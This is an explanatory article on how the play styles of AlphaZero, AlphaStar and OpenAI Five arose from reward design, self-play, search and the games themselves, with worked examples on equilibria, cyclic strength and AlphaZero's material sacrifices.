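# Where the play styles of AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five came from

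## What are these three systems, and what is a play style?

AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are computer programs that learned to play difficult games better than almost any human. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2. All three drew attention for how they played as well as for how often they won. For example, AlphaZero gave up pieces early in a game for advantages that took a long time to show, and OpenAI Five sought out large team fights. No engineer wrote these habits into the programs, so they need another explanation.

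The three systems appeared between 2017 and 2019. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero in December 2017. In a longer match a year later, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). AlphaStar followed in 2019. It played under anonymous accounts on StarCraft II's public ranking system and placed above 99.8% of ranked players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It then won 99.4% of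 7,257 games against the public, although that figure includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned.

By 2026 these systems are no longer current, but the method behind them is still in use. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with a general way of learning but notes that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Play style has also become a research subject, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, discusses how to define and measure it.

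### The three games

Chess players roughly track a game by *material*, the total value of the pieces each side has left. The usual scale gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. This scale isn't part of the rules. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a player can win with much less material than the opponent. A *sacrifice* is a move that deliberately gives up material for something else, such as an attack on the king or more freedom for the remaining pieces. The first moves of a game are its *opening*, and common openings have names. Shogi is similar to chess on a larger board, but players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own. In Go, players place identical stones to surround territory, and there are no draws under the rules AlphaZero used.

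StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time war game, played here by two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources that the player spends on buildings and army units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Spending on workers brings in more resources later but leaves the base weakly defended at first, so a great deal depends on the *build order*, the sequence in which a player makes the first buildings and units. Each player also picks one of three *races*, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Players can't see most of what their opponent is doing unless they send units to look. Sometimes strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no single strategy is best against every opponent.

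In Valve's game Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other. Each player controls one *hero* with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march along three paths, or *lanes*, towards the enemy base. Killing creeps and enemy heroes brings gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves abilities. Players call the killing blow on a creep a *last hit*. *Towers* guard the lanes, and each team's main building, the *ancient*, stands behind them. The game ends when one team's ancient is destroyed, usually after about 45 minutes. A team must keep deciding whether to gather gold or fight, and which heroes get the gold. Human teams usually favour a few strong heroes over the *support* heroes who help them. OpenAI Five played a reduced version, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units.

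### How the programs learn

All three systems use *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the *reward*. In chess, for example, the reward is +1 for winning the game. The program being trained is the *agent*, and its *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. A Dota 2 hero near an enemy might attack with probability 0.7 and retreat with probability 0.2. A neural network computes these probabilities. Roughly, training adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights to make actions that led to good results more likely.

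The network also produces a *value*, its estimate of the reward still to come. For AlphaZero this is the expected result of the game, which equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A safe position and a risky one can therefore have the same value. A chess position with a value of 0.3 could be one that AlphaZero expects to win 30% of the time and otherwise draw, or one that it expects to win 65% of the time and otherwise lose.

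*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. A designer picks a factor γ slightly below 1, and a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its full amount. Berner and colleagues express this as a *horizon*, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds for OpenAI Five. At a horizon of 180 seconds, the reward for a tower that falls three minutes from now counts for about 37% of its full amount, and for one that falls in ten minutes, less than 4%. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds over its training. In its June 2018 account of the system, OpenAI used a half-life instead, which is about 0.7 of the horizon. AlphaStar did not discount the result of the game, and AlphaZero's network learned to predict the undiscounted result from every position.

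In *self-play*, an agent trains against current or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero's opponent in chess therefore improved as AlphaZero did. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns from human examples. AlphaStar first learned to predict what a human would do next in a recorded game, such as which building the player would order. Imitation learning alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players.

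*Tree search* means looking ahead before choosing a move. To assess a bishop taking a pawn, for example, the program runs through likely replies, the answers to those replies and so on, and uses its network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations for every move, favouring moves that the network gave a high probability or a high value and that the search had not yet tried often. In matches, it played the move that the search had visited most. Its play therefore came from both a network and a search, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five acted directly on their networks' outputs.

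### What went into each system

| | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final result | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss, with no discount | A bonus for winning, discounted |
| Extra rewards | None | Pseudo-rewards for following a strategy from a human game; also a penalty for leaving human-like play | 20 further hand-set entries, for gold, health, deaths, towers and so on |
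| Human data | None | 971,000 recorded games | Statistics of which items humans buy, used to vary training games |
| Opponents in training | The latest version of itself | A league of current and frozen agents | Its latest version in 80% of games, older versions in 20% |
| Search during play | Yes | No | No, though a search program picked the heroes before a match |
| Hand-scripted parts | None beyond the rules, the encoding of board and moves, and a cap on game length | No scripted play, but a cap on actions per second | Buying items, improving abilities, choosing which items to carry, the courier that delivers them |

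AlphaZero learned from winning alone, while OpenAI Five had a shaped reward, one that also gives credit for events on the way to a win. AlphaStar fits neither description. Its reward for the result was as bare as AlphaZero's, and Vinyals and colleagues left out the discount "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games", but its training also optimised other terms. In many games the agent received a *strategy statistic*, a summary of one human player's build order and units, together with pseudo-rewards for staying close to it. Each type of pseudo-reward was switched on with a probability of 25%. The agent was also penalised throughout whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the network that had imitated humans.

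OpenAI Five's extra rewards, such as the one for destroying a tower, were for events that its designers thought would help it win, whereas AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards were for resembling a particular human's play, whether or not that helped in the game. The pseudo-rewards were meant to keep many strategies in use during training. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it tries aircraft, and random trial would hardly ever get it past that stage. In the public games, AlphaStar played without a strategy statistic and was free to choose its strategy. But its network was still the product of all that training, so its play style did not come only from learning to win.

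OpenAI said in 2018 that OpenAI Five used no human data. For the learned policy, this is close to the truth, because the network began with random weights and never imitated a recorded game. The later paper names one exception, the item statistics in the table. Human knowledge also shaped the rewards, which Berner and colleagues chose at the start of the project from team members' familiarity with Dota 2 and changed only slightly afterwards. Scripts written by people also made some of the choices a spectator would notice. For example, any apparent preference for certain items came from a fixed shopping list.

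### Play style and how to observe it

A *play style* is a regular way of choosing between options where other players of similar strength choose differently. A single spectacular sacrifice is not a style, because it may never happen again, and neither is taking an undefended queen, because every competent player does it. Comparing players of similar strength helps separate style from skill. AlphaZero and Stockfish were fairly close in strength. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839, taking about 57% of the available points, so a difference in how the two programs treated material could be a difference in style. OpenAI Five was so much stronger than its public opponents that comparing their play means little, and professional teams are a better comparison.

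*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* goes further and treats style as structured patterns in decisions that reflect an agent's hidden preferences and beliefs. Nobody can observe those directly, so style has to be inferred from behaviour. The narrower definition is a safer starting point because it picks out the same patterns without assuming that they reflect preferences, which is a separate and harder question.

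Most of what people know about the style of these systems comes from experts who watched them. For AlphaZero, the main sources are the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, who analysed thousands of its games. Sadler described pieces that "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". The great strength of such commentary is that experts notice things nobody thought to count. But "purpose" is Sadler's interpretation, and the moves would look the same even if the word did not apply. The former world champion Garry Kasparov found the style "much like my own", which suggests how much these judgements depend on the observer's own point of reference. The occasion also matters, because these remarks appeared in DeepMind's announcement, and Sadler and Regan had a book on AlphaZero coming out the following month. Berner and colleagues call OpenAI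 Five's style "difficult to analyze rigorously" and offer what they call the flavour of human players' comments.

Counting is less open to this kind of colouring, because anyone can repeat a count and get the same answer. Silver and colleagues took the 12 openings that humans had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and plotted how often each one appeared in AlphaZero's games over the course of training. Similarly, Vinyals and colleagues plotted the average number of each unit that the Protoss agents built as training went on.

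A count of an agent's choices doesn't show why it made them. An agent that builds few aircraft may have a habit of avoiding them, or it may have met opponents against whom aircraft were useless. The opening figures are also hard to interpret because an opening depends on both players, and in self-play both were AlphaZero. In training, the program chose moves partly at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, with extra noise to encourage exploration. In matches it always took the most visited move, so an opening that was common in training may not have been common against Stockfish.

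More recent measures are meant to restore some of the context. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024) proposes a single score for how alike two players' styles are. It groups game situations at several levels of detail and uses, among other things, the Jaccard index, which is the share of items in either of two collections that appear in both. The paper tests how well the score sorts human players by style in two games, one of them Go, and also proposes using it to measure how diverse a set of trained agents is. Such a score can show that two agents play differently but not how, so someone still has to look at the games to find out whether the difference lies in sacrifices or in something less striking.

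The remaining method is to compare *checkpoints*, saved copies of the same agent from different stages of training. In OpenAI's 2018 account, heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, gathered gold in their lanes after several hours, and followed basic human strategies after several days. Berner and colleagues describe a slower change in the long training run that followed. Early versions prioritized large group fights over gathering resources, and tended either to win in under 20 minutes or to lose long games in which they could not catch up. Later versions still favored group battles but concentrated resources in their strongest heroes, much as human teams do, and avoided fights when behind. Unlike a single match, a series of checkpoints shows when a habit appeared and whether it lasted.

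It also mixes style with skill. A later checkpoint is nearly always a stronger player, so the condition about similar strength is rarely met. The early group fights may have been a style, or they may have been what a team does before it has learned to recover from a bad start. OpenAI Five's network and game also changed during training. Over ten months, OpenAI made more than twenty major changes to the network, the information it received and the actions open to it, and Valve released new versions of Dota 2. A habit that faded in December could have faded because the game had changed. Rerun, the second full training run that OpenAI made from scratch with the final code, removes most of that difficulty because the game and the network stayed fixed. But some training settings still changed during Rerun. The horizon doubled from 180 to 360 seconds, and the weight that set how far the heroes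 shared one another's rewards rose from 0.3 to 0.8.

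## How can a habit be traced to the reward, the opponents or something else?

The most direct way to find out where a habit came from is to train the agent again with only one thing changed, such as the reward or the opponents, and see whether the habit changes. Suppose a Dota 2 agent starts large fights early in the game. If a second agent, trained the same way but without any reward for killing heroes, doesn't do this, the habit came from the reward. If the fights disappear when the agent keeps its reward but trains against human teams instead of copies of itself, the habit came from self-play.

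Some habits will pass both tests. A reward for kills might lead to early fights only if the opponents are also willing to fight, in which case removing either the reward or the willing opponents ends the habit. A habit that passes neither test may have a third source, or it may have two sources that are each enough to sustain it. If early fights earn kill rewards and also win games, an agent without the kill rewards will keep fighting early.

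In self-play, the opponents are copies of the agent, so a new reward changes how they play too. A strict test would be to train the agent with the new reward against opponents saved from the old run. Without that step, a comparison can show that the reward matters, but not whether it affects the agent directly or through its opponents.

Ševčík's 2026 student paper, *Reward Design Selects Coordination Regimes in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to the reward half of the test. Ševčík trained teams of two knights and two archers to hold off zombies under seven different rewards, keeping the game and the learning method the same. Each reward had five training runs with different random numbers. When agents earned a bonus for staying alive and a penalty for a teammate's death, the knights stood in front of the archers. When agents shared rewards with nearby allies,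 the whole team moved in a tight cluster. But a reward with a small competitive element produced play much like the baseline, in which agents earned rewards for their own kills.

The clustering also came from the agents' limited view of the map. When Ševčík kept the shared reward but let the agents see the whole map, the team stopped clustering.

This is decent evidence that the reward can change a team's formation while the game stays fixed. But the paper is short, and it uses a small, modified game. The zombies don't learn, so the result has no bearing on self-play. The best team also lasted 701 steps on average and the worst 432, so some of the differences in behaviour may reflect skill rather than style.

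### Sources other than the reward and the opponents

The most important alternative explanation is the game itself. If strong play requires a habit, every strong agent will end up with it, whatever its reward and whoever its opponents were. In Ševčík's game, some zombies carry shields that only knights can break. Because of this rule, losing a knight hurt every team far more than losing an archer, under all seven rewards. One can test for this kind of source by changing the rule, or by checking whether strong agents with very different training share the habit.

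The other sources each have a test of their own:

| Possible source | A change that would test it | What it might explain |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Train without it, or with games by different players | A build order that is popular among humans |
| Network | Use a different type of network | A pattern on the board that the program misjudges |
| Search | Change the number of simulations per move | A sacrifice that pays off many moves later |
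| Exploration | Start some training games with the strategy already under way | A good strategy that the agent never uses |
| Scripted parts | Read or replace the script | OpenAI Five's choice of items |
| Chance | Repeat the training with different random numbers | A fixed choice between equally good moves |

Chance is easy to overlook. If two agents with different rewards play differently, that alone doesn't show that the reward caused the difference, because two agents with the same reward might have differed just as much. This is a serious possibility for agents that learn only from winning.

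### Why a win-only reward leaves style open

Chess, Go and two-player StarCraft II are *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player can do better by changing only their own. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all lead to the same expected result.

To prove this, suppose a game has two equilibria, with expected results v and w for the first player. The first player's strategy from the first equilibrium guarantees at least v. The second player's strategy from the second equilibrium holds the first player to at most w. If the players use these two strategies, the expected result must be at least v and at most w, so v can't be greater than w. Swapping the two equilibria shows that w can't be greater than v either, so they are equal. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric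 Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove a similar result for populations of agents.

If two chess strategies both hold a draw against perfect play, a win-only reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other, even if one exchanges pieces at every opportunity and the other keeps as many as possible on the board. OpenAI Five's shaped reward can separate two strategies that win equally often, because it also gives credit for things like gold and towers. OpenAI also ran a small sparse-reward experiment that trained on the win or loss alone, so its reward could not separate such strategies.

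However, the equality holds only against best play. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a game with an added option that always forces a tie. An agent that always takes this option is playing an equilibrium strategy, but it never wins. Another equilibrium strategy might also be safe against a perfect opponent and win often against a careless one. Opponents make mistakes during training, so strategies that exploit those particular mistakes earn more reward. This is one way opponents can shape a style even though the reward is only for winning.

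As far as anyone knows, none of the three systems reached an equilibrium, but a similar problem arises in practice because many choices are so close in strength that the better one is hard to detect in training. If one move wins 51% of the time and another 50%, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes roughly 20,000 games with each.

When two moves are equally good, a very simple learner can come to play one more often by chance. Suppose a game consists of one choice between moves A and B, and both always win. The learner starts with a weight of 1 for each move and picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. After each win, it adds 1 to the weight of the move it played. The probability of A is 1/2 at first. If the learner happens to pick A, that probability rises to 2/3, and after a second A it rises to 3/4.

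Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After 1,000 games, every possible split between A and B is equally likely, from all A to all B. The learner has about a 20% chance of having played one of the moves in at least 90% of its games. One more win then changes the probabilities by less than a thousandth, so the habit is stable. Another run of the same program could settle on the other move with the same reward, game and opponents.

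AlphaZero's training is more complicated but has a similar feature. When moves have equal value, its search visits them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already gives them, and the network then learns to match those visits. If one move has a higher probability early in training, little corrects the difference except the noise that AlphaZero adds for exploration. One training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward or the opponents produced a habit, although this doesn't show that chance produced any particular one.

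### What self-play adds

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the choice of opponents can decide what an agent does. An agent that starts with rock and always learns the best reply to its latest self will switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeat this cycle forever. Each version beats the one before, so the agent appears to improve at every step even though the fourth version is the same as the first. If training stopped at that point, the agent would always play rock. This would look like a strong preference, even though one more step of training would have replaced rock with paper.

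In *fictitious play*, the agent learns the best reply to the average of all its past selves. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the agent keeps its current move when two moves tie for best. It starts with rock and replies with paper. Against this history of half rock and half paper, paper earns +0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent plays paper again. After one rock and three papers, scissors earns +0.5 and paper only +0.25, so the agent switches to scissors.

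The agent plays scissors six times, then rock nine times, then paper twelve times. The runs keep getting longer, but each one makes up a smaller share of the whole history. After 100 runs, or almost 15,000 rounds, the agent has played rock 34.0% of the time, paper 32.7% and scissors 33.3%. These shares approach the equilibrium of one third each.

Only the average converges, though. The newest version still plays the same move every time, so an opponent who knew that move would always beat it. To play the equilibrium, one would have to pick a past version at random for each game.

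Vinyals and colleagues gave this danger of endless cycles as a reason for training AlphaStar in a league. They also ran a smaller experiment, on one map and with one race, that changed only how the agent's opponents were chosen. Agents that trained against their latest selves reached a high rating but were more forgetful, meaning that their worst results against their own past versions were poorer. Changing only the opponents is the right way to test whether they cause a habit, but this experiment measured strength and forgetting. An agent could forget how to beat an old strategy without visibly changing its favourite build order, so the experiment is better evidence that opponents affect robustness than that they affect style.

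### Transitive and cyclic strength

Real games are not as bad as rock-paper-scissors, because some players are simply better than others. Balduzzi and colleagues separate these two aspects of a game. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus one half. In a purely *transitive* game, each agent has a rating f, and the ratings settle everything:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely *cyclic* game, the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w is zero for every agent v, so each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game described by such a φ is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to training language models on preferences, rates each agent by its average result against the whole population and treats whatever the ratings don't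 explain as cyclic.

Suppose, for example, that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The recipe rates A 10 percentage points better than B or C, and rates B and C as equal. It also finds a cycle in which A gains 20 points against B, B against C, and C against A. C's 60% against A is therefore 50%, minus 10 points because C is the weaker agent, plus 20 because its strategy works well against A's.

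Training an agent against its own latest version works well for the transitive part of a game. A new version that beats the last one has a higher rating, so it should beat all the earlier ones too. The agent also learns more from an opponent of similar strength than from one it always beats. In the cyclic part, a new version can beat the last one and still lose to an earlier one.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on two games they chose because they are highly cyclic. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. A 5–5–0 split beats 4–3–3, which beats 6–2–2, which beats 5–5–0. The researchers compared self-play with three methods that train new agents against mixtures of earlier ones, and the final self-play agent did worst in both games. Some of that gap came from comparing one agent with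 whole populations. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in the other game but slightly beat two of the three alternatives in Blotto.

The split only covers differences between agents that affect who wins. Two agents that win equally often against each opponent count as identical, even if one constantly sacrifices pieces and the other never does. So a play style doesn't have to be a cyclic strategy, though it can be one.

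Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the amount of cycling in real-world games depends on how well the agents play. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for transitive strength and width for the amount of cycling among agents of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to play as badly as possible. It is wide in the middle, where many strategies each beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows again near the top because few strategies hold up against very strong opponents.

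To look for this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues took about 1,000 agents for each of nine games and sorted them into layers. They computed an equilibrium mixture over all the agents, removed the agents in it as the first layer, and repeated this with the rest. A layer with many agents corresponds to a wide part of the spinning top. Most of the games were played on small boards, but one was the much larger StarCraft II, with agents from AlphaStar's league.

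Very long cycles have been proved to exist in full-sized Go, but they were not measured. The proof relies on players being able to convey a lot of information through their moves before the game is decided. In principle, someone could build agents that recognise each other by their early moves and then win or lose according to a prearranged list. Those cycles are real, but ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such agents.

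The spinning-top picture is therefore plausible, but the measurements supporting it are rather limited. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), called the paper borderline in its meta-review and accepted it partly for its novel perspective. If the picture is right, a habit that is part of a cycle should be more common in half-trained agents than in very strong ones. The picture also gives a reason to train against many opponents, since a small group may not cover the wide middle of the top and can keep cycling through the same strategies there. Czarnecki and colleagues found that population size did affect whether learning converged.

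### A weakness in strong Go programs

A program that is strong against familiar opponents can still be weak against unfamiliar ones. Several of the strongest Go programs trained by self-play lose to otherwise weak opponents who steer the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones. The programs rarely encounter these groups in training and evaluate them badly. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* lists KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among the programs affected.

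These programs are strong in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that deliberately strange play could now beat the best programs, as 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim isn't a test, but it suggests that he doesn't think the weakness has been fixed.

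*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) provides older, more careful evidence. It tested three defences, none of which held against newly trained attackers. The first was to include examples of the attack in KataGo's training. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after some further training it won 92% of its games with a slight variant of the same strategy. The second was to train a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games, although it won less often when the defender searched further ahead.

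The third repair is the most useful for tracing the source of the weakness. The affected programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small local patches, so the type of network was an obvious possible cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program by self-play with a vision transformer instead, and the attack still worked. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent that only plays opponents that judge groups the same way it does may never lose by misjudging ring-shaped ones.

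The second repair fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. It changed the opponents in 18% of the defender's games, and the defender learned to handle the attacks it met but not ring-shaped groups in general. It still played itself in the other 82%, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a much wider range of opponents would have had.

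## Why does AlphaZero give up material?

AlphaZero gives up material because its training rewards only the result of the game, so a pawn or a queen matters only as far as it helps to win. This explains why AlphaZero can sacrifice, but not why a sacrifice would ever be the better move. The reasons for that lie in chess itself, the search, and the opponents AlphaZero learned from.

### One training game, step by step

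Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), describe the training as a loop between a network and a search. The network turns a position into move probabilities, p, and a value, v. Its weights, written θ, are random at the start, so at first both outputs are meaningless. A training game then goes like this:

1. AlphaZero runs its 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows promising or little-tried moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates this position, and the search adds the answer to the averages of the moves that led there.
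2. The search returns π, the share of visits that each move received, and AlphaZero picks its move in these proportions.
3. Both sides play like this until the game ends. The result, z (+1, 0 or −1), becomes the label for every position in the game, from the point of view of the side to move.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

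The adjusted network plays the next games, and the loop starts again. For chess, the full training run took nine hours, 44 million games and 700,000 adjustments, each based on 4,096 positions.

The term (z − v)² compares the network's predicted value, v, with the game's result, z. If positions of a certain kind lead to a win with probability W, a draw with probability D and a loss with probability L, the average error is W(1 − v)² + Dv² + L(1 + v)². Its slope is 2(v − (W − L)), so the error is smallest when v = W − L. AlphaZero's value therefore comes out as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

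The term −π·log p compares the network's move probabilities with the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% of its visits, a network that rated them equally gets an error of 0.69, while one that predicted 80% and 20% gets 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore teaches the network to favour the moves that the search favoured after looking ahead, and the next search starts from the network's new probabilities. If a sacrifice does well in the search, the search explores it more in later games. The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising chance details of particular games.

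This formula has no term for material, attack or beauty. The network's input marks where each type of piece stands, so the network can learn from the results of games that the side with more pieces usually wins. It can learn the exceptions in the same way.

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played, by contrast, scored a position by adding up features that people had designed, each multiplied by a weight. Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper lists material, king safety and the mobility of the pieces among these features. Giving up a pawn lowered Stockfish's score at once, so it would sacrifice one only if other features made up the difference or its search found compensation later, such as a capture.

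### A pawn for a better result

Suppose AlphaZero can either keep a pawn or give it up for an attack. Keeping the pawn gives it an estimated 20% chance of winning, 70% of drawing and 10% of losing, so the value is +0.10. Giving up the pawn changes those chances to 40%, 40% and 20%, so the value is +0.20. AlphaZero gives up the pawn for the higher value, even though its risk of losing doubles.

In tournament scoring, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½, the sacrifice raises the expected score from 0.55 to 0.60. A human who needs only a draw to win the tournament would probably keep the pawn, and AlphaZero could do the same if draws were scored differently.

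Calling this move a "sacrifice" relies on human piece-counting, which puts AlphaZero down a point. By its own estimate, AlphaZero has gained 0.10 and given up nothing. By the same calculation, it would keep the pawn if the attack were worth only +0.05, so the reward doesn't favour sacrifices as such.

AlphaZero sometimes gives up material when it is already winning and doesn't need it. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on nine chess variants, one of which lets players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did this in 52.5% of games. It usually captured a pawn, but 1% of these captures took its own queen, mostly for no good reason in positions it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly. If the value is close to +1 with or without the queen, keeping her barely increases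 the expected reward.

The percentages in the pawn example would come from games AlphaZero played against itself. An equally strong opponent punishes bad sacrifices, so AlphaZero can't learn to rely on tricks that only work against weak players. But the opponent also shares its misjudgements, as with the ring-shaped groups in Go, so it may not refute an attack that both sides overrate.

AlphaZero's search could also encourage sacrifices. Stockfish used a *minimax* search, which assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply, while AlphaZero averages the values of the positions it has searched. Suppose a sacrifice allows three replies, worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to AlphaZero. Minimax scores the sacrifice at 0.1, but AlphaZero scores it at 0.3 if it has visited the replies equally often. As the search goes on, more visits go to the opponent's best reply, and once the replies have 80%, 15%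 and 5% of the visits, the score has fallen to 0.15. So AlphaZero can score an attack that leaves only one good defence higher than a minimax search would, at least for a while.

Silver and colleagues had a different reason for averaging. A neural network makes occasional large errors, which tend to cancel out in an average, whereas minimax can carry the largest one to the top of the search. It is uncertain whether averaging also makes AlphaZero sacrifice more, but one could test this by giving the same network a minimax search and counting its sacrifices.

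### The matches against Stockfish

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It played white, which moves first, in 25 of its wins.

The conditions were open to objections. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to spend longer on difficult moves. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. It searched about 70 million positions per second, or more than four billion in a minute, so it could store only a small fraction of them. AlphaZero also ran on different hardware, using four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

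The 1,000-game match of 2018 answered most of this. Both programs had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero also played a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong *opening book*, a stored list of good first moves. Other matches started from common human openings or from the championship's openings. AlphaZero won all these matches, and also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

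The programs still ran on different hardware, and there is no neutral way to remove that difference because Stockfish couldn't use AlphaZero's chips. DeepMind also ran all the matches itself. These objections matter more for judging which program was stronger than for judging style. Stockfish was an excellent defender under either set of conditions, and the 2018 results make it unlikely that AlphaZero's style worked only against a handicapped opponent.

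In one game from the 2017 match, AlphaZero, playing White, made a long-term sacrifice. On move 30, it took a pawn with its bishop. After the captures that followed, Stockfish had an extra bishop and AlphaZero an extra pawn, which put AlphaZero two points behind on the usual scale. AlphaZero never won the bishop back. For the rest of the game, Stockfish's extra bishop moved only between four squares near its own king, partly because Stockfish's pawns blocked it. AlphaZero won on move 52.

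It's harder to say how typical this game was. Silver and colleagues published 10 games from the first match and 20 from the second, and wrote that AlphaZero had sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage "in several games". They gave no rate, and there is no matching figure for Stockfish. Most of the games were draws, and a sacrifice that leads to a draw is less likely to be included in a selection of memorable games. The matches are therefore strong evidence that AlphaZero could sacrifice successfully against a top program, but weak evidence of how often it did.

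### What experts found in the games

Sadler and Regan, who had access to unpublished games and AlphaZero's evaluations, give the fullest description of the style in *Game Changer* (2019). One chapter covers sacrifices for "time, space and damage", where time means extra moves and space means room for one's pieces. Others cover restricting the opponent's pieces and advancing the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. The book presents sacrifices as part of a broader style in which active pieces and attacks on the king are very important.

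Sadler and Regan believe AlphaZero gives up material because its use of probabilities lets it head for positions that are promising in general, without first having to find a forced win. This fits the training target, since v is a forecast of the result and doesn't depend on any particular winning line.

The book's main advantage over the published selections is the large number of games behind it. But it's a book of instruction, and its chapters use games that illustrate their themes well. DeepMind also cooperated closely on the book, and one of its researchers, Nenad Tomašev, reviewed the chess content. Sadler and Regan note that much of AlphaZero's play agrees with what humans already believed about chess.

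Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that human games don't contain, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn one square to drive the bishop back. This prepares a queen sacrifice, although it looks like a waste of a move. In one line of AlphaZero's search, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, having also won a pawn, for a total of 7 points of material in return for 9. White then continues to bring out the other pieces. Because of the pawn move, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better.

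If Black's pawn has not moved, the same queen sacrifice loses. Both versions of the position have the same pieces, so counting them doesn't show whether the sacrifice works.

This sacrifice never took place in a game, however. AlphaZero considered it while calculating, but the line it rated most likely went differently. Schut and colleagues also chose their positions for being new and complex. The example therefore shows that AlphaZero's evaluation allows this kind of sacrifice, but not that AlphaZero often makes one.

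In two other puzzles, which are closer to everyday play, AlphaZero is behind in material and doesn't try to win it back. In the first, it advances pawns on the side of the board where the kings stand, and the grandmaster who saw the puzzle chose the same first move. In the second, it advances a pawn on the other side, which the same grandmaster rejected because Black could then try to hold on to the extra material. So strong humans also play on when they are a pawn down, and the difference may be in how willing they are to stay behind in material.

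Schut and colleagues offer several conjectures about why AlphaZero places less weight on material than humans do. AlphaZero never learned the rules of thumb that human beginners learn. It has no reason to hurry, and it can calculate enough to survive in complicated positions that a human might avoid. Humans also sometimes complicate a game in the hope that a weaker opponent will make a mistake, but AlphaZero learned against an opponent as good as itself. The first conjecture is the easiest to test, for example with chess networks trained without self-play.

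### Does AlphaZero value the pieces differently?

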